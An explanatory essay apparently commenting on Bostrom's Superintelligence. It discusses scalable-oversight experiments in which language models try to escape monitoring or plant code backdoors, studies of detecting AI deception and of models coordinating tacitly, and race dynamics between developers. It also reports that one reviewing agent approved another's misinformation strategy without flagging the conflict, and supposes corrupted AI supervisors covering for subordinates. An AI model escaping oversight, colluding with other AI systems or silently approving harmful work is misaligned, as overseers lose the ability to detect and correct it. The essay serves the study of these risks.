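Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker AI can catch or stop a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent the escape. They compared the models' general ability using Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. They then fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, with intermediate models overseeing in steps where that helped.

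| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

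The result for debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimated rates generally fall as the gap widens or the supervised system gets stronger. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, so the figures for 400 points are extrapolations.

The mathematical part of the study bears more directly on Bostrom's small steps. Suppose that extra intelligence helps both sides equally. Let D be the total gap between the first overseer and the final system, and let A be the overseer's advantage against an opponent of equal intelligence, both in rating points. If the project crosses the gap in n equal steps, each newly approved system oversees the next one, and every step has to succeed. The chance that they all do is

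(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n).

With D = 800 and A = 400, one big step succeeds 9 percent of the time, two steps 25 percent and four steps 33 percent. Sixteen steps succeed only 13 percent of the time, because there are so many chances to fail. With no advantage (A = 0), one step succeeds 1 percent of the time, and adding steps lowers the chance further. Small steps are therefore useful only if the overseer has an advantage at equal intelligence. Bostrom's one-way surveillance, simulations and reset buttons are meant to provide such an advantage, and the overseers in these games had nothing comparable.

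The low success rates also come from tests in which Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive or escape, whereas Bostrom's subagents start out well motivated. If one enhancement in ten corrupted them and the panel missed 90 percent of those cases, only 9 percent of enhancements would cause undetected corruption. But the researchers tested only single steps, using models available in early 2025, and calculated the results for a whole chain. In a real hierarchy the failures might not be independent, because a corrupted supervisor could cover for its subordinates.

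Better tools can make up for some of an overseer's weakness. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether small language models could detect deception by larger ones. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the deceiver grew more capable. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when the judge only extracted simple facts and a conventional logic program drew the conclusions. This result is encouraging for questions that people can break down into checkable facts, but nobody knows how to break down the question of whether an emulation still cares about the right things. A project could also have strong agents criticize one another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that larger models produce work that is harder to fault but are also better at finding faults. Mutual criticism helps only if the critics don't secretly cooperate with the agents they criticize.

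### Emulations or artificial agents

Although Bostrom's example uses emulations, he also considers an institution made of artificial agents (pp. 205 and 206). Social scientists can't reliably predict revolutions even among ordinary people, and they might do worse with enhanced emulations and worse still with AIs, but Bostrom sees reasons for hope. Digital agents of either kind would start without power, and a project could copy them. It could test one agent thoroughly and then fill thousands of posts with copies of it, which Bostrom compares to the effect of interchangeable parts on manufacturing. But many copies can fail in the same way at once, a risk that *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also raises.

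Artificial agents might be easier to predict than emulations if they had simple designs and explicitly stated goals. Today's language models have neither, which weakens that argument for now. Emulations would have fear, pride, remorse and attachments to friends and family, which help people predict what someone will do. They would also have human body language, which makes intentions harder to hide. An artificial agent might have none of these traits, and it might take gambles that no human would or become much more capable after a small change to its code. Such a jump would undermine the staged upgrade, which relies on examiners who are only slightly less capable than the agents they examine.

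Bostrom also fears that superintelligent agents could coordinate with little or no communication by working out what the others would do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games that included picking the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often did as well as people or better, though they failed when the obvious answer depended on subtle cultural knowledge, and longer reasoning didn't help. They coordinated substantially better with models from the same family.

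The last result is a bad sign for any institution staffed with copies, although matching answers is far easier than organizing a revolt. The result may apply to emulations even more than to AIs. If an emulation and her supervisor are copies of the same person, she could judge whether the supervisor would join a rebellion by asking herself what she would do. Monitoring every conversation wouldn't prevent that. A project could use copies of several different people, but it would then have more minds to test. Emulations still seem the better candidates for the staged upgrade, because they start with human motives and their examiners know from experience what those motives are like.

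Bostrom doesn't assume that adding checks always makes a system safer, because every extra part can also fail (p. 206). Shen and colleagues saw a small example in their software teams. One agent wrote a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. The researchers suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, since each can assume that another is responsible for the ethics.

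Bostrom mentions a simpler alternative for a fully artificial system in a note (p. 295, note 39). A single agent might weigh several perspectives before acting, without having a separate mind for each one. That would avoid the risk of a revolt among subagents, but it would make it harder for the system to test a change on one part of itself and reverse it if the result is bad.

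## What happens to both methods when many powers compete

Both methods need developers who want a well-motivated superintelligence and have time to test for one. If many powers compete, other developers would have the same tools but less time and different aims. Bostrom describes such a world in Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, *Multipolar scenarios*. He refers back to it in Chapter 12, on value loading, when he considers whether a project could support layers of supervisors.

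Bostrom starts from a model associated with the economist Robin Hanson, with little regulation, strong property rights and cheap digital minds (p. 160). Shulman explains that as long as an emulation can earn more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody will profit from making another copy. Copying continues until wages fall to the cost of the hardware, leaving each emulation just enough to keep running. A kind of emulation that was even slightly more productive could then outbid the others for computers.

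### Motives chosen for profit

Owners could raise productivity by changing how their workers feel. Bostrom expects digital equivalents of drugs or neurosurgery to make an emulation's mood easy to adjust, so owners would make workers as happy as was most profitable (p. 170). If people work best when they are joyfully eager, the emulation economy could be close to paradise. But in most jobs, the most productive mood might be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which it would be.

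This is emulation modulation with a different test of success. Makers who wanted a less vengeful emulation would check that she could still stand up for herself, but an employer might consider that ability a defect.

Instead of using drugs, employers could also copy people who were already compliant. Bostrom thinks investors would profit most from "voluntary slaves," who work for bare subsistence and might even donate any surplus to their owners (p. 167). Even if only one applicant in 10,000 would gladly accept such terms, an employer could scan that person and fill every post with copies. These workers would live much the same way whether they were legally slaves or free laborers.

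An employer might also erase a tired emulation at the end of the day and start again from a rested copy. Bostrom imagines a worker who remembers graduating at the top of his class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech (p. 169). He is eager to start and not much troubled that he will be erased by evening. Daily resets would also keep workers from plotting. An employer can test one prepared state many times, but the results become less reliable as the emulation has new experiences (p. 288, note 20). Resets would suit a shop assistant, who may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but not someone writing a book.

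Bostrom assumes here that people have already perfected ways of shaping motives (p. 168), so a technical solution to value loading wouldn't prevent any of this. Shulman worries about competition while these methods are still unreliable. If some alteration made emulations more productive but sometimes drove them insane or changed their values, firms that refused it might go under. Firms in such a market would find it very hard to keep upgrading in stages, with a panel that waits until it is satisfied that a change is harmless.

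Over a longer period, there might be no human motives left to protect. Emulations might hand over arithmetic, conversation and eventually personal decisions to specialized modules, and those who kept doing these things themselves would lose out to more efficient competitors. Bostrom considers it possible that this would end in a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings (p. 173).

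### Superorganisms and Hanson's reply

Shulman argues that competition would favor superorganisms, because emulations who accept deletion are cheaper and more flexible. Their owner could save a worker's state when she is most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Such emulations would also be easier to sell. A firm that had trained an outstanding emulation would normally need the courts to stop customers from copying her without paying, but an emulation who shared the firm's aims would refuse to cooperate with the copying.

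Some people might accept deletion on these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer leaned toward the view that she dies. Even an emulation who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another, because if she cares equally about two copies, she won't want either to sacrifice the other for its own benefit.

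A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubts that a ban would last. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that didn't. The country that allowed them might also be more willing to fight. If retaliation would destroy 90 percent of the attacker's population, each self-interested citizen would face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose members it could soon replace from stored copies.

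Bostrom points out that a law against deleting emulations without their consent would increase this advantage, because firms with ordinary emulations would have to support obsolete workers forever, whereas members of a superorganism would delete themselves (p. 178). He also notes that copying alone doesn't produce a shared goal, because a copy of a selfish man looks after itself, not the original (p. 289, note 38). Creating a superorganism requires being able to give many agents the same final goal. That only partly solves the problem of controlling what machines want, since the goal need not be a good one.

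This partial solution could end the multipolar world. Large organizations waste effort on office politics and on supervising people with their own interests. With uniformly committed members, a firm or state could grow much larger before these problems held it back. A government could also staff its police, army and civil service with loyal emulations, which would make coercion easier. Bostrom thinks both effects could help one power become a singleton.

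Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and the members of a team more closely than the citizens of a nation, even though larger groups would gain a great deal from coordinating. He infers that maintaining shared values on a large scale takes a lot of effort, because the parts of a big system adapt to local conditions, their values drift apart, and the differences have to be found and corrected. Constantly returning workers to one saved state would prevent drift but also discard what they had learned, and there may be no easy way to merge copies who have specialized in different jobs.

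Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and die when it can no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would cost little extra. Hanson accepts that copies of the same highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, which might make organizations somewhat larger, but he sees no reason in this to expect one that covers the world.

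His historical evidence comes from minds that nobody could copy or reset, and Shulman expects emulation to remove those limits. The point about lost learning is stronger, at least for most of the economy. It is weaker for police and guards, whose employers may care more about loyalty than invention. A would-be singleton would need loyal police more than inventive workers elsewhere in the economy.

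Hanson has also argued that good law matters more than robots' values. In his comparison, someone choosing a country to retire in would care more about low prices and protection from crime than about the inhabitants' values. Similarly, he thinks people could live comfortably on their savings among far more capable robots, provided the law that protected human property was also the law the robots used to keep the peace among themselves. Bostrom agrees that secure property rights could let total human wealth grow even if people had completely failed to control what machines want (p. 166), but he adds that the machines might find ways to take that wealth, perhaps very quickly. Hanson's proposal still depends on what the strongest robots want, because they would have to keep enforcing the law even when they no longer needed humans' help to enforce it.

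### Consent under supervision

Even a project with good intentions would have to treat its emulations harshly to run the hierarchy of supervisors in Chapter 12, with its one-way surveillance and its buttons for punishment and deletion. Bostrom says it sounds like "a rather horrible North Korean labor camp" (p. 205). To make it less so, he suggests, the project could use only volunteers and let them withdraw at any time. It could also store the emulations it stopped running and commit to restarting them in much better conditions once the dangerous period was over. Those who stayed could live in very comfortable virtual surroundings, with plenty of time for sleep and recreation.

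Revival would at least benefit the individual who had suffered, unlike the pleasure that Emma's makers might have offered to later copies of her. In an earlier note, Bostrom compares this kind of restitution to religious ideas of an afterlife (p. 290, note 8). The emulations would have to trust whoever later controlled the computers to keep the promise, and in a multipolar world that might be a rival that had never made the promise.

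The right to leave has a more immediate weakness, which Bostrom explains in note 36 (p. 294). The project must offer this right in good faith, and that rules out some kinds of tampering with an emulation's feelings or judgment. If her makers gave her a terror of being paused, or made her unable to think clearly about her options, she would stay and appear in the records as a willing volunteer. Emulation modulation can therefore invalidate the consent that makes institution design tolerable.

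Keeping the two apart would be difficult. In Bostrom's hierarchy, supervisors may be able to alter their subordinates' emotions directly, and an adjustment meant to make an emulation more loyal would probably also make her less willing to leave. Resets, which the note doesn't mention, raise a similar problem. If an emulation decides on Thursday to withdraw and her supervisor returns her to Wednesday's state, she no longer remembers deciding. To make the right effective, a project would need to deny its supervisors some of these controls, and each control it gave up would make the hierarchy less secure.

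In the tentative proposals of *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) treat consent as necessary but insufficient. An AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but consent may not be enough if somebody engineered it, or if one unusually compliant mind copied itself into "an enormous exploited underclass." They would also try not to create minds that would probably be miserable, including ones that would be glad to have been created. This rules out the anxious version of the emulation economy, even if its workers are willing. But they don't think designing a digital mind with particular motives is generally wrong.

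Bostrom and Shulman see possible benefits in changing minds that already exist, such as breaking an addiction or making a promise that lasts. But they worry about changes that remove the wish to undo them. An emulation who has become fanatically loyal to her employer, for example, won't ask for her old motives back. An attacker could also experiment on one copy of a mind until he found a way to manipulate it, then use the same method on all the other copies.

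One safeguard they suggest is to let an earlier saved state of the same mind see the effects of a change and approve or veto it. A copy of an emulation saved on Wednesday could look at Friday's version and say whether she would want to become her. This could expose a terror of being paused that someone had installed, as long as the copy was saved before the tampering. It would do less for someone whose employer had picked her for her compliance, since her earlier self would be just as compliant.

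### What the safeguards cost in a race

All of this takes computing power. Suppose a careful project lets its emulations work 8 hours in every 24 and roughly doubles their number by adding supervisors, who each use as much computing power as a worker. For the same amount of work, it would need about six times as much computing power as a rival that had no supervisors and replaced tired workers with fresh copies. Bostrom thinks a well-resourced project without competition could afford to treat its emulations humanely. He writes that an enterprise in a highly competitive situation may be unable to afford this unless it can be sure that its competitors will bear the same cost (p. 205).

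A simple model in Chapter 14 shows how strong the pressure could be (pp. 247 and 248). Several teams race to build a superintelligence, and each team's performance is its capability minus what it spends on precautions. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so the only equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice, is for every team to spend nothing on safety. The danger falls as differences in capability matter more and rises with the number of teams. On average, it also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Teams take fewer risks if each has a stake in the others' success, so Bostrom recommends that they invest in one another.

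### A lead in emulation

A project far enough ahead of its rivals would escape much of this pressure. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, argues that emulation could turn a short lead into a very long one. Her example is the four-year lead the United States had over the next country to build a nuclear bomb. A team with that lead whose emulations ran at a thousand times human speed would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety before its closest rival caught up. Emulations would also speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they were studying would not seem to them to get faster. Bostrom gives a similar example in Chapter 14, where a six-month lead at a speedup of 100,000 gives the researchers fifty thousand years (p. 244).

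Neither example works unless the emulations keep caring about safety. Bostrom assumes that they are cooperative, safety-focused and patient, but nobody knows what fifty thousand subjective years would do to a human mind. Resetting the emulations daily would be the easiest way to prevent drift, but it would erase their research. Salamon suggests repeatedly testing people and giving them carefully defined roles, though she adds that moral objections might prevent this. The plan to buy time would therefore need something like institution design from the start, and perhaps emulation modulation too.

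Salamon also says that emulation is not a stable end state, because simulated researchers could design advanced AI faster than human ones. Bostrom calls this a second transition, and it adds a second risk (p. 243). Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. If developing emulations first carries a 15 percent chance, and the emulations then reduce the risk of the AI transition to 20 percent, the total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 32 percent. The total risk is slightly higher than 30 percent even though emulation cut the risk from AI by a third. With a 15 percent risk at each transition, the total would be about 28 percent, a small improvement.

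The move to AI could also upset a balance between emulation powers. In Chapter 11 Bostrom argues that once research runs at digital speed, a lead of a few days might be enough for one power to develop the next technology and take control (p. 177). If technology spread between rivals just as quickly, for example through spying, the lead would matter much less.

Trying to make emulation come first might also backfire. Salamon lists hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as requirements for emulation, and all three would also speed up AI that imitates the brain. Bostrom fears that such AI would be especially unsafe, since engineers could assemble it from copied pieces without fully understanding it, and it would not have human motives by default (pp. 244 and 245). Salamon thinks emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she is least certain whether anyone could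 make it arrive first.

Bostrom thinks promoting emulation would appeal most to someone who is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI and not too worried about brain-like AI, multipolar outcomes or a second transition. That person would also expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default, and would want superintelligence neither very early nor very late (p. 245). Emulation and AI now seem much less likely to arrive together than they did in 2014, because AI has advanced far faster than brain emulation.

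### Agreements between rivals

Without a long lead, a humane project would need its rivals to accept the same restrictions. A treaty could require every power to give its emulations rest and let them leave, but violations would be easy to hide because they would happen inside computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor any hardware that could run digital minds, including private machines. A digital inspector could search a computer, report whether a crime was taking place and then forget everything else it had seen. Shulman proposes joint teams of trusted copies from each side. The copies would send only short public messages and would regularly be reset to a saved state so they couldn't carry secrets home.

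Interviewing leaders with a reliable lie detector might help too, but Bostrom describes a way around it (p. 181). A leader could order subordinates to cheat and hide it from her, then have her memory of the order erased so that she believes her own denial and passes the test.

Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots," AIs that two powers would trust to enforce an agreement. If the powers built one together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. To avoid this, the less skilled side could build the bot alone and let the other side inspect it, provided the less skilled side could make one that worked. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them, and warn that the same technology could help companies form cartels and make dictators harder to overthrow. Threats of punishment might not deter emulations willing to die for their group,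 so a treaty might have to penalize the group's goals or the people who created the group.

Bostrom acknowledges in Chapter 11 that an enforcer strong enough to bind rival states on matters of vital security would in effect be a singleton (p. 182). The assurance that makes decent treatment feasible in a multipolar world might therefore end multipolarity. He thinks this could still turn out well, because the powers designing the enforcer might be superintelligent and better able than humans to control its goals. He closes the chapter by warning that even lasting multipolarity would not guarantee an attractive outcome (p. 184).

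In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) takes no position on whether one company or several should develop artificial general intelligence. He notes that if one company declines to build something harmful, a competitor may build it instead, which is an argument for having one leading company or very few. He proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in whichever companies lead, so that rival countries would profit from their success and might be less willing to race. In a preamble, Bostrom calls this model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. The paper is about AI companies, not emulations, but the proposal resembles the mutual investment he recommended in 2014. Shared ownership could make rivals less afraid of coming second, but they would still need inspectors to find out how a company treated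 the minds in its computers.
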